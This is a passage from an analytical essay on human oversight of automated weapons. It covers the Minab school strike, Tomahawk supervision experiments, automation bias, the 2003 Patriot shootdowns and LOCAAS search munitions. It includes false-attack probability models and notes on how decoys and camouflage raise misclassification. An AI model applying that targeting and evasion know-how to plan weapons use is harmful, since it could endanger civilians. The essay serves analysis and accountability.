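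The weapon was very probably a Tomahawk. Just Security, a legal journal, lists the evidence: a video of a Tomahawk striking the Revolutionary Guard naval facility next to the school, fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts, and the fact that no other country in the war is known to have the missile. The video is weaker evidence about the school itself because it shows the strike next door. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* noted that no US official had offered evidence for this. In June Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The Associated Press concluded that at least one American missile hit the school, but could not establish how many munitions hit it.

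The preliminary military investigation found that US forces had hit the school by accident, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The building had once belonged to the naval base, but by 2016 the Iranians had walled it off and turned it into a school. The Belgrade planners had the wrong location for the organisation they meant to hit, whereas the Minab planners apparently had the right location for a building that was no longer military.

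At least one American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but used a software tool that had no link to the official target database, The Decoder reported, citing the Los Angeles Times. Reviewers went over the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" (Kaine, 2026), but according to the Los Angeles Times, they never reached the commanders.

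Commanders did have a more general warning, according to the CNN reporter Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. His sources said that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets at the start of the war, bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software for developing targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. If it is true, it is the more serious failure, because a fresh look would probably have shown that the site was a school. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that recent satellite images clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The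 school also had a website.

Some people initially suspected artificial intelligence, because American forces were using a system called Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify points of interest. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed analysts who had missed changes in the imagery and overlooked public information.

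Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which everyone there knew were out of date. The lists exist to protect sites like this school, but nobody has shown that the update would have covered it in time.

### Watching the missile, or watching the school

A cruise missile leaves more time to reconsider a strike than a falling bomb does. The launch point for the Minab strike is not public, but a Tomahawk fired from 500 km away would fly for about 34 minutes. If it was a Block IV or later missile with a working data link, a controller could have redirected it at any point in the flight.

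But nothing in the missile's messages would have given the controller a reason to do so. The useful information was at the target. The Associated Press describes a clear, bright morning, with hundreds of children believed to be at the school and staff phoning parents to pick them up after news that bombs were falling on Tehran. A drone overhead might well have shown children in the yard and families at the gate. In Belgrade, by contrast, nothing visible from above identified the building as an embassy.

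So a live view of the target could have saved lives in Minab, if someone had been watching that building and could reach the missile's controller. Those conditions would have been hard to meet on the first morning of a war, with many targets under attack at once. Checking a recent satellite image would have been a better way to find the school, since anyone who had one could have done so years earlier and without time pressure.

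Zachary Cohen reported that Central Command had held the investigators' findings since April, and that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The day after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the defense secretary and the CIA director issued a joint statement admitting an error, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Cohen and Tenet, 1999).

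### Errors in target data

Both targets went through repeated review. The trouble is that reviews add much less protection when they draw on the same information. Suppose a target file contains an error, and each of n reviewers has a chance m of missing it. Suppose also that there is a chance s that all of them consult a source with the same error in it, in which case none of them can catch it. The chance that the error survives is then:

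P(missed) = s + (1 − s) · mⁿ

To use invented but plausible numbers, if three reviewers each miss one error in ten, fully independent checks (s = 0) would let through one error in 1,000. If s is only 5 percent, about one in 20 gets through. Adding a fourth reviewer would barely change that rate, but phoning someone who has been to the building might reduce it.

It is hard to say how often such errors happen. Hamre testified that the Belgrade embassy strike was the only case, among about 900 targets in the campaign, in which planners had placed the target in the wrong building. But he also listed three other cases in which people had identified the wrong target, and 14 cases of unintended damage whose cause the Pentagon had not yet determined. Other errors may have gone unnoticed because they hit something less prominent than an embassy, such as an empty warehouse. The overall rate of wrong-target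 errors is therefore probably higher than one in 900, and even that rate would produce five or six errors in a campaign against 5,000 targets.

Tenet said the data were so poor because intelligence agencies build their databases to catalogue targets, not places to avoid, and because upkeep is unrewarding work that managers cut first. He promised faster updates and a system for reporting when embassies move. Hamre suggested that each target file should describe how the analyst had found the location, with stricter standards for office buildings in cities. Hamre's proposal would probably have exposed the guesswork in Belgrade, but it would not have helped in Minab, where the location was correct and the file needed a recent confirmation of what the building was for. If CNN's sources are right, the software already warned commanders that such confirmations were missing but let them proceed anyway.

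## The US Navy experiment on supervising up to 16 missiles

The satellite link on the Block IV Tomahawk created the new job of supervising missiles in flight, and the Navy had to decide how many to assign to each operator. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 Navy personnel on a simulation in which they handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance held up with 12 missiles and fell significantly with 16.

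### What the participants controlled

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulated console. The right-hand screen showed a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar giving launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The left-hand screen had a chat window and a table called the decision matrix, with missiles down the side and targets across the top. Each cell showed the time left to send that missile to that target, or was empty if the missile could not go there.

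When a new target came up, the participant chose a missile to redirect to it, following orders and rules of engagement set in advance. Redirecting the nearest missile might leave a runway with fewer missiles than the planners wanted, while a missile that its original target didn't need might arrive too late.

Meanwhile, participants kept receiving status reports from the missiles and questions from a superior, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30. The questions were hidden tests of workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Response time indicated workload, because a participant with attention to spare should answer quickly, and accuracy indicated situation awareness.

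Computers did all the flying and navigating. They also ruled out any missile that lacked the fuel or the right warhead for a new target. The participants handled only part of the outermost control loop, mission management. The new target arrived by data link with an order to attack it, so the participants chose which missile to send after someone else had decided to attack.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* rates mission management in this experiment as management by consent, which looks slightly too high. An earlier paper by Cummings and Guerlain, *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, explains that the simulation was to list every missile that could reach the target and recommend none of them, so the participants apparently chose the missile themselves.

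### What happened at 16 missiles

With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and on situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain saw a similar decline in studies of air traffic controllers handling similar numbers of aircraft.

*Automation Architecture* accordingly lists 12 as the most Tomahawks one person can control. This is a reasonable reading, but nobody tested 13, 14 or 15, so the real limit could be as high as 15. The study also found no significant drop at 12, but with only 42 people it could have missed a small one.

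The finding on situation awareness is less certain than the finding on performance. In 2004, Cummings reported no significant differences in situation awareness between workload levels in what seems to be the same experiment. She suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat window used to measure participants' awareness was also causing some of them to lose it. The later analysis may have compared the sessions differently.

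The experimenters had repeatedly told participants that retargeting came first and chat came last, but many answered every waiting message before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. Cummings labelled people "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after the retargeting alert. Chatty participants had lower overall scores, but the correlation was only −0.29, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. She called the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. The distraction was realistic, since chat was a primary means of communication between Navy ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

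### Utilization and the 70 percent threshold

Counting missiles is a crude way to measure how hard someone is working, because 16 missiles on undisturbed routes may need less attention than four that all need new targets. Cummings and Guerlain therefore also looked at utilization, the share of working time in which an operator is busy with a task:

utilization = time spent on tasks ÷ total working time

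An operator who spends 21 minutes of a 30-minute session on tasks has a utilization of 70 percent. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent is a valid threshold for predicting when performance will decline significantly, and suggested that the same threshold might apply to other kinds of work.

It may seem odd that people start to fail with nearly a third of their time free. Part of the reason is that tasks do not arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, vary in length in the way that simple queueing models assume, and one person takes them in order, then the average wait before the person starts on a task is:

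average wait = utilization ÷ (1 − utilization) × average task length

If a task takes a minute on average, a new task waits one minute at 50 percent utilization, about 2 minutes 20 seconds at 70 percent, and nine minutes at 90 percent. In the earlier example of the mobile launcher, missile C could be diverted for only seven minutes, so at 90 percent utilization the chance to divert it would often be gone before the controller got to it. A sensible controller would take urgent tasks first, but this helps only if the controller notices which ones are urgent. Controllers also need some of their apparently free time to look over the map and keep track of changes.

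Under the formula, waits get longer as the percentage rises, with no sudden jump at 70 percent. How much waiting is too much depends on the job, so the 70 percent threshold is probably more useful as a warning sign than as a fixed rule.

There is also some doubt about whether high utilization causes poor performance. If two operators each get 20 retargeting tasks in half an hour, one who spends a minute on each has a utilization of 67 percent, while one who spends 85 seconds on each has a utilization of 94 percent. The second operator's high utilization is partly a result of being slow, so it would accompany poor performance even if being busy did no harm.

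Even so, a navy could use the figure to estimate how many controllers it needs. According to *The Decision Ladder*, the Navy foresaw launching up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If all of them were in the air together, that would take 11 controllers at 12 missiles each, or eight at 16 each, though controllers handling 16 would probably perform worse. Neither estimate includes the work of coordinating the controllers, which the experiment could not measure because it tested people working alone.

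### Ranked advice and automation bias

One way to let a person handle more missiles is to have the computer suggest which one to send. Before building the full simulation, Cummings and Guerlain tested this idea on paper with 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. The students trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz.

Each student solved two retargeting problems using a printed decision matrix. For one problem, the matrix also ranked three possible missiles with small circles, black for the best fit and white for a poor fit. The ranking reflected the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and its target, and the missile's remaining loiter time.

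The computer's top recommendation was wrong for half the students. These students had intelligence that the computer's formula could not include, and that intelligence made a different missile the right choice. Cummings and Guerlain give examples of what such a formula would leave out, including a report that another target will probably appear soon.

The advice made students significantly faster, whether or not it was correct, but not significantly more accurate overall. They generally chose the right missile when the advice was correct, but significantly more of them chose the wrong one when it was incorrect (p = 0.024).

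This looks like automation bias, but the students who got bad advice also had a harder problem, with an extra piece of information to consider. Some may have overlooked the intelligence report and would have made the same mistake without any circles. The statistical test is also a little doubtful, because it is meant for paired answers and the good and bad advice apparently went to different students. Cummings and Guerlain said that the result did not establish cause and effect.

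They also cite Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those given correct advice by a computer did better and those given wrong advice did worse. The comparison with unaided pilots makes it much more likely that the wrong advice itself caused the worse performance.

Each student saw the computer's advice only once, so they had no chance to learn how far to trust it. In real operations people learn this over weeks, which may make automation bias worse. *Automation Architecture* describes an experiment on unmanned combat aircraft, reported by Dunlap in 2006, in which the aircraft's proposals were usually correct. Operators got used to accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. Experience and training don't remove the bias entirely. *AI Safety and Automation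 Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that cockpit interface design contributes to it even among airline pilots.

Cummings and Guerlain left ranked advice out of the later simulation because of the paper test, so the figure of 12 missiles comes from people who had to compare the options themselves. With rankings, they would have decided faster and might have managed 16, but in some of those decisions they would just have been agreeing with the computer. Increasing the number of missiles an operator can supervise can therefore reduce human control, and this wouldn't be visible in a study that reported only the number of missiles.

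### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, the usual real-world example of automation bias, involved more than a missed 15-second veto, according to the investigations.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile in self-defence.

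In the British account, people decided to fire and had a minute to think, which is different from a 15-second veto. That account deserves more weight for the Tornado because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

Waiting a minute could have been enough to prevent the shootdown. The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

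The battery sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of challenge. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was flying nearby. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered models from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. Even a careful battery crew would have had little evidence that the computer was wrong.

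The second case involved a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, and accounts of it conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. It explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Rather than switch to semi-automatic mode, they kept the system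 in automatic mode and had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

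Hawley wrote from memory many years later, but his version explains how the launch could happen without anyone intending it, which the official summary does not. If he is right, the step that commanders had added to give people more control set off the launch. The officer did not know, or forgot in the moment, what his order would do in that mode.

Both accounts fit the findings of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for Iraq, where the system had to pick out nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If it mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile there, about half its alarms would be false. An operator who has learned that the computer is nearly always right about any given aircraft could easily overlook that its alarms are much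 less reliable.

The board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought that training was still too short, and noted that similar mistakes kept happening in tests whenever events departed from the script. He called an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Training has remained a problem elsewhere in the American forces. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck (2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed the shootdown of one of the service's own F/A-18s on a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

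### How far the missile result can be trusted

The 2007 experiment is good evidence that one person can redirect about 12 highly automated missiles in a simulation of this kind when someone else chooses the targets. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war. The job did not yet exist, so no participant had done it before. Controllers with years of experience might manage more than 12, but they might also have come to trust the computer too much.

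The sessions were also short and eventful, whereas a general who asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns described the Patriot operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The experiment could therefore show when people become overloaded, but not whether they would still be alert at the end of a long, quiet watch.

The number applies to one type of weapon and one kind of task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a later study of experienced drone operators, found that one person could supervise up to 15 aircraft, but only to check that their systems were working. The researchers ran a second study, on managing missions, because these checks were only part of the job.

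The scoring is a bigger limitation. Cummings's 2004 overall score combined the speed of a decision with its accuracy, meaning how well it fitted the orders and the rules of engagement. A participant who stopped to wonder whether the new target was a military one would have lost points for being slow. No one would have died if a participant chose badly. Cummings (2006) warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids raise ethical problems, including problems of accountability, that are not always recognised as such, but the experiment was not designed to detect them.

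Judging targets would take much more time than matching missiles to them. If a controller spent five minutes checking each new target, as the commander did in the example of the mobile launcher, 70 percent of an hour (42 minutes) would cover eight checks and leave two minutes for everything else. In practice other people do most of this checking, so the figure of 12 depends on how well they do it.

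Giving chat a low priority is also less clearly right in a war than in the laboratory. Cummings suggested that software might hold back the less relevant messages until the operator was free, which would probably have improved the scores. But in Belgrade the only warning came from an officer outside the targeting process, who telephoned because he had a doubt. A similar warning might reach a missile controller as a chat message, and a controller who had learned to deal with retargeting first might not read it until after the missile had hit.

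## Wide-area search munitions that find their own targets

The controllers in the Navy's experiment always knew which target a missile was flying to, because somebody had already picked it. In a wide-area search munition, software picks the target, so users need to know how often it picks the wrong one. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is a useful example because the US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed it to work without an operator and later tested it with one. An Air Force engineer also published the mathematics of errors in weapons of this type.

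### A weapon for targets that move

A mobile launcher can easily drive off before a Tomahawk arrives, as the missile's time budget showed. The Air Force wanted LOCAAS for such targets. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a reference entry, lists the weapon's expected missions as interdiction (attacking enemy forces before they reach the battle), suppressing air defences, and theatre missile defence. Since LOCAAS hits ground vehicles, missile defence presumably meant destroying the launchers.

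An aircraft would carry the munitions most of the way and release them. Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* lists the munition as 36 inches (91 cm) long and about 90 pounds (41 kg) in weight. A small jet engine could keep it flying for about half an hour at 370 km/h, some 230 metres above the ground. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the search area as 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. Since the munition would fly about 185 km in half an hour, this implies its sensor would cover a strip roughly 600 metres wide, or 3.8 square kilometres a minute.

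Gregory Marzolf, an Air Force major writing at Air University, argued for going further by putting small munitions over likely target areas before any target had appeared. A weapon would then already be overhead when a launcher came out of hiding. He acknowledged that this needs intelligence good enough to predict where targets will emerge. It also means that some munitions will search places with nothing to attack, which greatly affects the error rate.

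### How it searched and classified

The original LOCAAS was fire-and-forget. According to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009), it flew a preprogrammed search pattern until it located a target or ran out of fuel.

It looked at the ground with a laser radar, or ladar. A ladar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return, which gives the distance to each point the light hits. Software can combine many such points into a three-dimensional picture of an object and compare its shape with those of known targets. Article 36's worry about a tractor giving off as much heat as an armoured vehicle therefore applies less directly to a ladar. A ladar is more likely to confuse things of similar size and shape, such as a missile launcher and a long lorry.

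The munition also used its ladar to determine how to attack. According to FAS, it could select its own aim point and set off its warhead to form a long penetrating rod, a slug or a spray of fragments, depending on how hard the target was.

Lockheed Martin (2003) reported that, in an October 2003 flight test, an aircraft released a LOCAAS at high altitude. The munition unfolded its wings, started its engine and flew through a series of waypoints to the target area. There its seeker identified the correct target and guided it to the point where a warhead would have gone off.

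Software of this kind has a limited set of possible answers. David Jacques, who taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology and had managed a demonstration programme for a search munition, describes them in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002) with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each type of object. In his basic scheme the software has templates only for targets, so it must declare every object it detects to be either one of those targets or "clutter". It has no category for a school bus, so it would declare the bus clutter, or a launcher if the bus looked enough like one. Designers can add templates for civilian vehicles, and this may help, but only for the vehicles they think of.

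Designers also have to decide how closely an object must match the target description before the munition attacks it. A strict threshold produces fewer false attacks but makes the munition miss more real targets, such as those partly hidden under a tree. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) varies the threshold during the flight to raise the chance of attacking the real target. If hitting the target were all that mattered, the best plan would be to start strict and become more lenient, because a munition that attacks the wrong object early gives up the rest of its search, while one that is nearly out of fuel has little search time left. But a false attack is just as harmful to people near the wrong object at the end of the flight as at the beginning, so a designer who cares about them would need to set a separate limit on false attacks.

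### Adding an operator

The Air Force had doubts about letting software choose targets. FlightGlobal's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reported that planners had added a data link to the next phase of the LOCAAS project because of questions about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting. The programme manager, Jack Cocchiarella, said there was interest in what a link could offer "for wide-area munitions and related rules of engagement".

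That June, Lockheed Martin (2003) announced a contract for what seems to be the same phase. The munition would send information about the targets it had detected to a command authority, which would authorise an attack on one of them. This arrangement, called management by consent, changes the weapon considerably, because the munition can report several candidates for a person to choose from instead of attacking the first thing that matches.

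Waiting for an operator's approval takes time. A LOCAAS covers about six kilometres a minute, so it has usually flown past an object before anyone can look at its report, and it must turn back if the operator approves the attack. An operator who takes five minutes to decide uses up a sixth of the munition's half hour of flight, and the launcher can be driven away in that time.

The company tested this version at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on 21 October 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the munition flew more than 40 nautical miles (74 km) in 15 minutes while its seeker searched for, identified and reported targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied the operator. In SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), a Lockheed Martin vice president said the test had demonstrated automatic identification, operator involvement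 and successful redirection of the weapon.

An operator could intervene in the last version of LOCAAS, at least on a test range with a working link. It is unclear how often the software would have needed correcting. Lockheed Martin counted five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead. Even a perfect record over five flights would be weak evidence of reliability, because a munition that failed 45 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

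### How the programme ended

Military Periscope records that the LOCAAS programme was cancelled before the weapon became operational, but the reason is less certain. In an internet forum post, *Would this have been tested at Groom?*, McDowell (2011) quotes a paper as saying that the technology had apparently worked by 2005 and that the Air Force abandoned it because senior airmen were uneasy about autonomous robots on the battlefield. This is weak evidence, since it is second-hand and gives no names. FlightGlobal's report, from an earlier stage of the programme, mentions doubts about accuracy and reliability. Better software might have resolved those doubts without satisfying officers who disliked the idea of a machine choosing what to attack. Cost may also have played a part.

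The unease is at least plausible, because other armed forces were also slow to adopt such weapons. In CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Paul Scharre noted that the Israeli Harpy was then the only loitering weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked by itself, although the technology to build one that hunts radars was decades old. He asked why, if simple search munitions are so useful, states had not built more of them.

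### The chance of attacking the wrong object

A munition with a low error rate for each object can still be quite likely to attack the wrong one, because it scans many objects before it finds its target.

Jacques starts with objects that could fool the software because they resemble a target. Imagine that these look-alikes are scattered at random over the ground, with an average of a per square kilometre, and that the software misclassifies each one with probability f. The munition then makes a · f false declarations, on average, for each square kilometre it searches. Divide the search area A into n small patches. The chance of no false declaration in any one patch is about 1 − afA/n, and the chance of none in the whole area is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the patches get smaller, the result approaches exp(−afA). Since a munition without an operator attacks at its first declaration,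 the chance of a false attack is:

P(false attack) = 1 − exp(−a · f · A)

This holds if the munition meets no true target first and its errors are independent of each other.

For example, suppose there is one look-alike for every five square kilometres (a = 0.2) and the software correctly rejects 95 percent of them (f = 0.05). In a search area of 50 square kilometres, which a LOCAAS could cover in about 13 minutes, the munition meets ten look-alikes on average. The expected number of false declarations is 0.2 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5, and the chance of a false attack is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 percent. The chance is lower than 50 percent because some searches would produce two or more false declarations, and the munition can attack only once.

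These values for a and f are illustrative. The table shows what happens when the area changes, or when a person checks each declaration and stops half of the false ones.

| Area searched | Human check | Expected false declarations acted on | Chance of a false attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 km² (all that a LOCAAS could search) | None | 1.13 | 68% |
| 50 km² | None | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 km² | Stops half | 0.25 | 22% |
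| 10 km² | None | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 km² | Stops half | 0.05 | 5% |

Reducing the search area from 50 to 10 square kilometres prevents more attacks on false targets than the human check does. To match it, the person would have to stop four out of five false declarations. This gives some support to Article 36's view that a commander exercises control by keeping the area small.

But a small area is only useful if the target is still in it. A circle of 50 square kilometres has a radius of 4 km, and one of 10 square kilometres a radius of 1.8 km. A launcher driving outward from the centre at 40 km/h leaves the large circle in six minutes and the small one in less than three. A commander with old information therefore has to choose between a large area with more look-alikes and a small area that the target has probably left.

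### Why it matters whether a target is there

The 39 percent applies to a search area with no true target in it. A real target lowers the risk, because the munition may find it first and destroy itself there. In Jacques's model, a munition looking for one target somewhere in the area reaches it without a false attack with probability:

P(reaches target) = (1 − exp(−afA)) ÷ (afA)

With the same numbers, this is 79 percent. If the software recognises the target 80 percent of the time when the munition reaches it, the munition attacks the target in 63 percent of searches, attacks something else in 25 percent, and searches the whole area without attacking anything in 12 percent.

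The munition performs much better when targets are plentiful. Jacques also considers an area with one target for every ten square kilometres, such as ground with a tank force spread over it. Under the same assumptions, the munition attacks a real target about 88 percent of the time and a look-alike about 11 percent of the time.

They look much worse under Marzolf's plan of sending munitions out before targets appear. If there is a single launcher in the area on only one flight in ten, the munition attacks it on about 6 percent of all flights and attacks something else on about 38 percent. That is about six false attacks for each real one, even though the software correctly identifies about 95 percent of look-alikes. The Patriot crews in Iraq had the same problem, with few real missiles among thousands of friendly flights. A data link with an operator would help, as would rules restricting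 such munitions to nearly empty ground, but a commander who knew only the 95 percent figure might not see the need for either.

Jacques wrote to help engineers measure how effective the weapon was, and in his main results a false attack counts only as a wasted munition. He notes that separate categories for civilian vehicles would let analysts estimate the harm to them. His conclusion about effectiveness still gives engineers a reason to reduce false attacks, which could also spare civilians. He writes that earlier analyses had found the rate of false attacks to be the most critical factor in whether these munitions succeed. In his example of a single target in 50 square kilometres, success began to fall rapidly once that rate (a · f) passed 0.01 per square kilometre, the same rate as in the example above.

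### Which assumptions fail in war

The formula assumes that look-alikes are scattered at random, but vehicles gather on roads, at junctions and in car parks. Jacques contrasts the search for a Scud launcher in a desert with the search for a command van near a motorway junction, where the rate of false attacks would be far higher. Averaging across areas hides this difference. If half of all search areas contain no look-alikes and the other half contain 20 on average, the chance of a false attack is zero in the empty areas and 63 percent in the crowded ones. The overall chance is 32 percent, which is lower than the formula gives for an even spread but far from the chance in either kind of area.

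Vehicles can also enter or leave the area while the munition is searching it. In 13 minutes, a car at 60 km/h covers 13 km, more than the width of the 50-square-kilometre search area. A planner who counted vehicles that morning or the day before might have the wrong value for *a* by the time the munition arrived.

The value of f is no more stable. Engineers can estimate it by flying the sensor over known vehicles, but it varies even with the viewing angle, and an enemy will try to raise it. Decoys are built to be misclassified, so they raise both a and f. Camouflage nets make the real target harder to recognise, so the munition spends longer searching among everything else. Parking a launcher in a row of lorries works as both decoy and camouflage. These measures take little money or skill.

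The assumption that the munitions make errors independently is probably the least realistic. Jacques gives an example with three types of look-alike, which the software mistakes for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. They make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the objects, so the average error rate is 10 percent. But if one munition has already misclassified an object, the chance that another will do the same rises to 14.5 percent, because the object is probably of the type most often mistaken for a target. Munitions that arrive along the same path would share even more errors because they would see the object from the same side. Jacques recommends sending them in from different directions.

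This matters when one munition must confirm what another has found. If their errors were independent, both would misclassify a look-alike with probability f², or 0.25 percent in the example, and the chance of a false attack over 50 square kilometres would fall from 39 percent to about 2.5 percent. If the second munition repeated half of the first one's errors, the chance would be 22 percent, the same as with the human check in the table. Confirmation can also prevent an attack on a real target, because both munitions must recognise it. In Jacques's calculations for two munitions, confirmation raised the chance of success from 20 to 49 percent where false attacks were common, but lowered it from 72 to 70 percent where they were rare.

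A human check also depends on independent information, as the Belgrade reviews did. A person who sees only the ladar image, already labeled "launcher", may agree with the label, while a person who has video from a drone is much more likely to notice that the object is a crane.

A false attack in this model is a classification error, which is not the same as an unlawful attack. Destroying a wooden decoy is a false attack but may hurt nobody. Attacking a correctly recognised tank counts as a success even if the crew are climbing out to surrender or the tank is beside a crowded clinic. Better recognition software would reduce mistaken attacks on lorries but would not help in either of the last two cases.

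### One operator and eight munitions

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh wanted such munitions to work in teams. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*, the project's Air Force sponsors imagined hundreds or even thousands of them flying in support of troops, with only a few human operators.

Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues (2006), in *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, suggested that such munitions might have uses besides attack, such as searching, relaying messages or assessing damage. They concluded that one operator could effectively control up to eight. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the review by Cummings and colleagues, describes this work as a demonstration in which the operator set high-level goals and did no flying or navigating.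 The munitions coordinated the rest among themselves, including detecting targets and choosing which munition was best placed to carry out the mission.

Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) had already built software for this kind of teamwork, described in *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*. The software started plans, shared information and assigned roles without a central controller directing every step. If one munition found a launcher, the team would need to send another to attack it and perhaps a third to look at the damage. Scerri and colleagues ran the software with 200 simulated munitions that found and destroyed ground targets in support of a piloted aircraft.

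Software can coordinate 200 munitions, but one person can control only eight because some of the operator's tasks take more work as the number of vehicles grows. Sycara and Lewis point out in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that an operator can direct any number of vehicles with a single act, such as drawing a search area on a map. But the work of approving targets grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. Timing several vehicles by hand so that they strike together is harder still, since each adjustment to one affects the others.

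In the false-attack example, eight munitions, each searching its own 50 square kilometres with the human check in place, would send the operator between three and four false declarations in 13 minutes, along with any real targets. The operator would have a few minutes for each. With 200 munitions there would be nearly 90 false declarations in the same time, or about one every nine seconds, so an operator who took ten seconds over each would fall steadily behind. The operator could still draw the search areas, but could not keep up with the checking.

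The level of automation determines what happens to the unchecked declarations. Cummings and colleagues rated mission management in the eight-munition demonstration somewhere between consent and exception. If an operator gets to only half of the declarations in time, and rejects four out of five false ones among those, the chance of a false attack by each munition is about 5 percent under management by consent. Under management by exception it is about 26 percent, because the unanswered declarations go ahead. But under consent half of the real targets also escape, so a commander in a hurry might prefer exception.

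The figure of eight is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many munitions to give a real operator. Cummings and colleagues noted in 2007 that the automation it assumed was not yet operational. The studies they reviewed were all simulations, and they observed that these generally relied on experts watching the operators and judging their performance acceptable, without a measure that would allow comparison. The operator's job is fairly easy if the software that detects targets works as assumed, but if it makes false declarations at anything like the rate in the example, the job changes because somebody has to catch them.

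A later Air Force experiment, reported in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009), did measure performance. Twelve men used a laptop simulation based on LOCAAS to manage 4, 8 or 16 munitions. They looked for targets, identified them with the help of pictures on a poster, and assigned munitions to them. In half of the trials they did this by hand. In the other half, software coordinated the munitions to strike at about the same time, and the participant authorised the attack.

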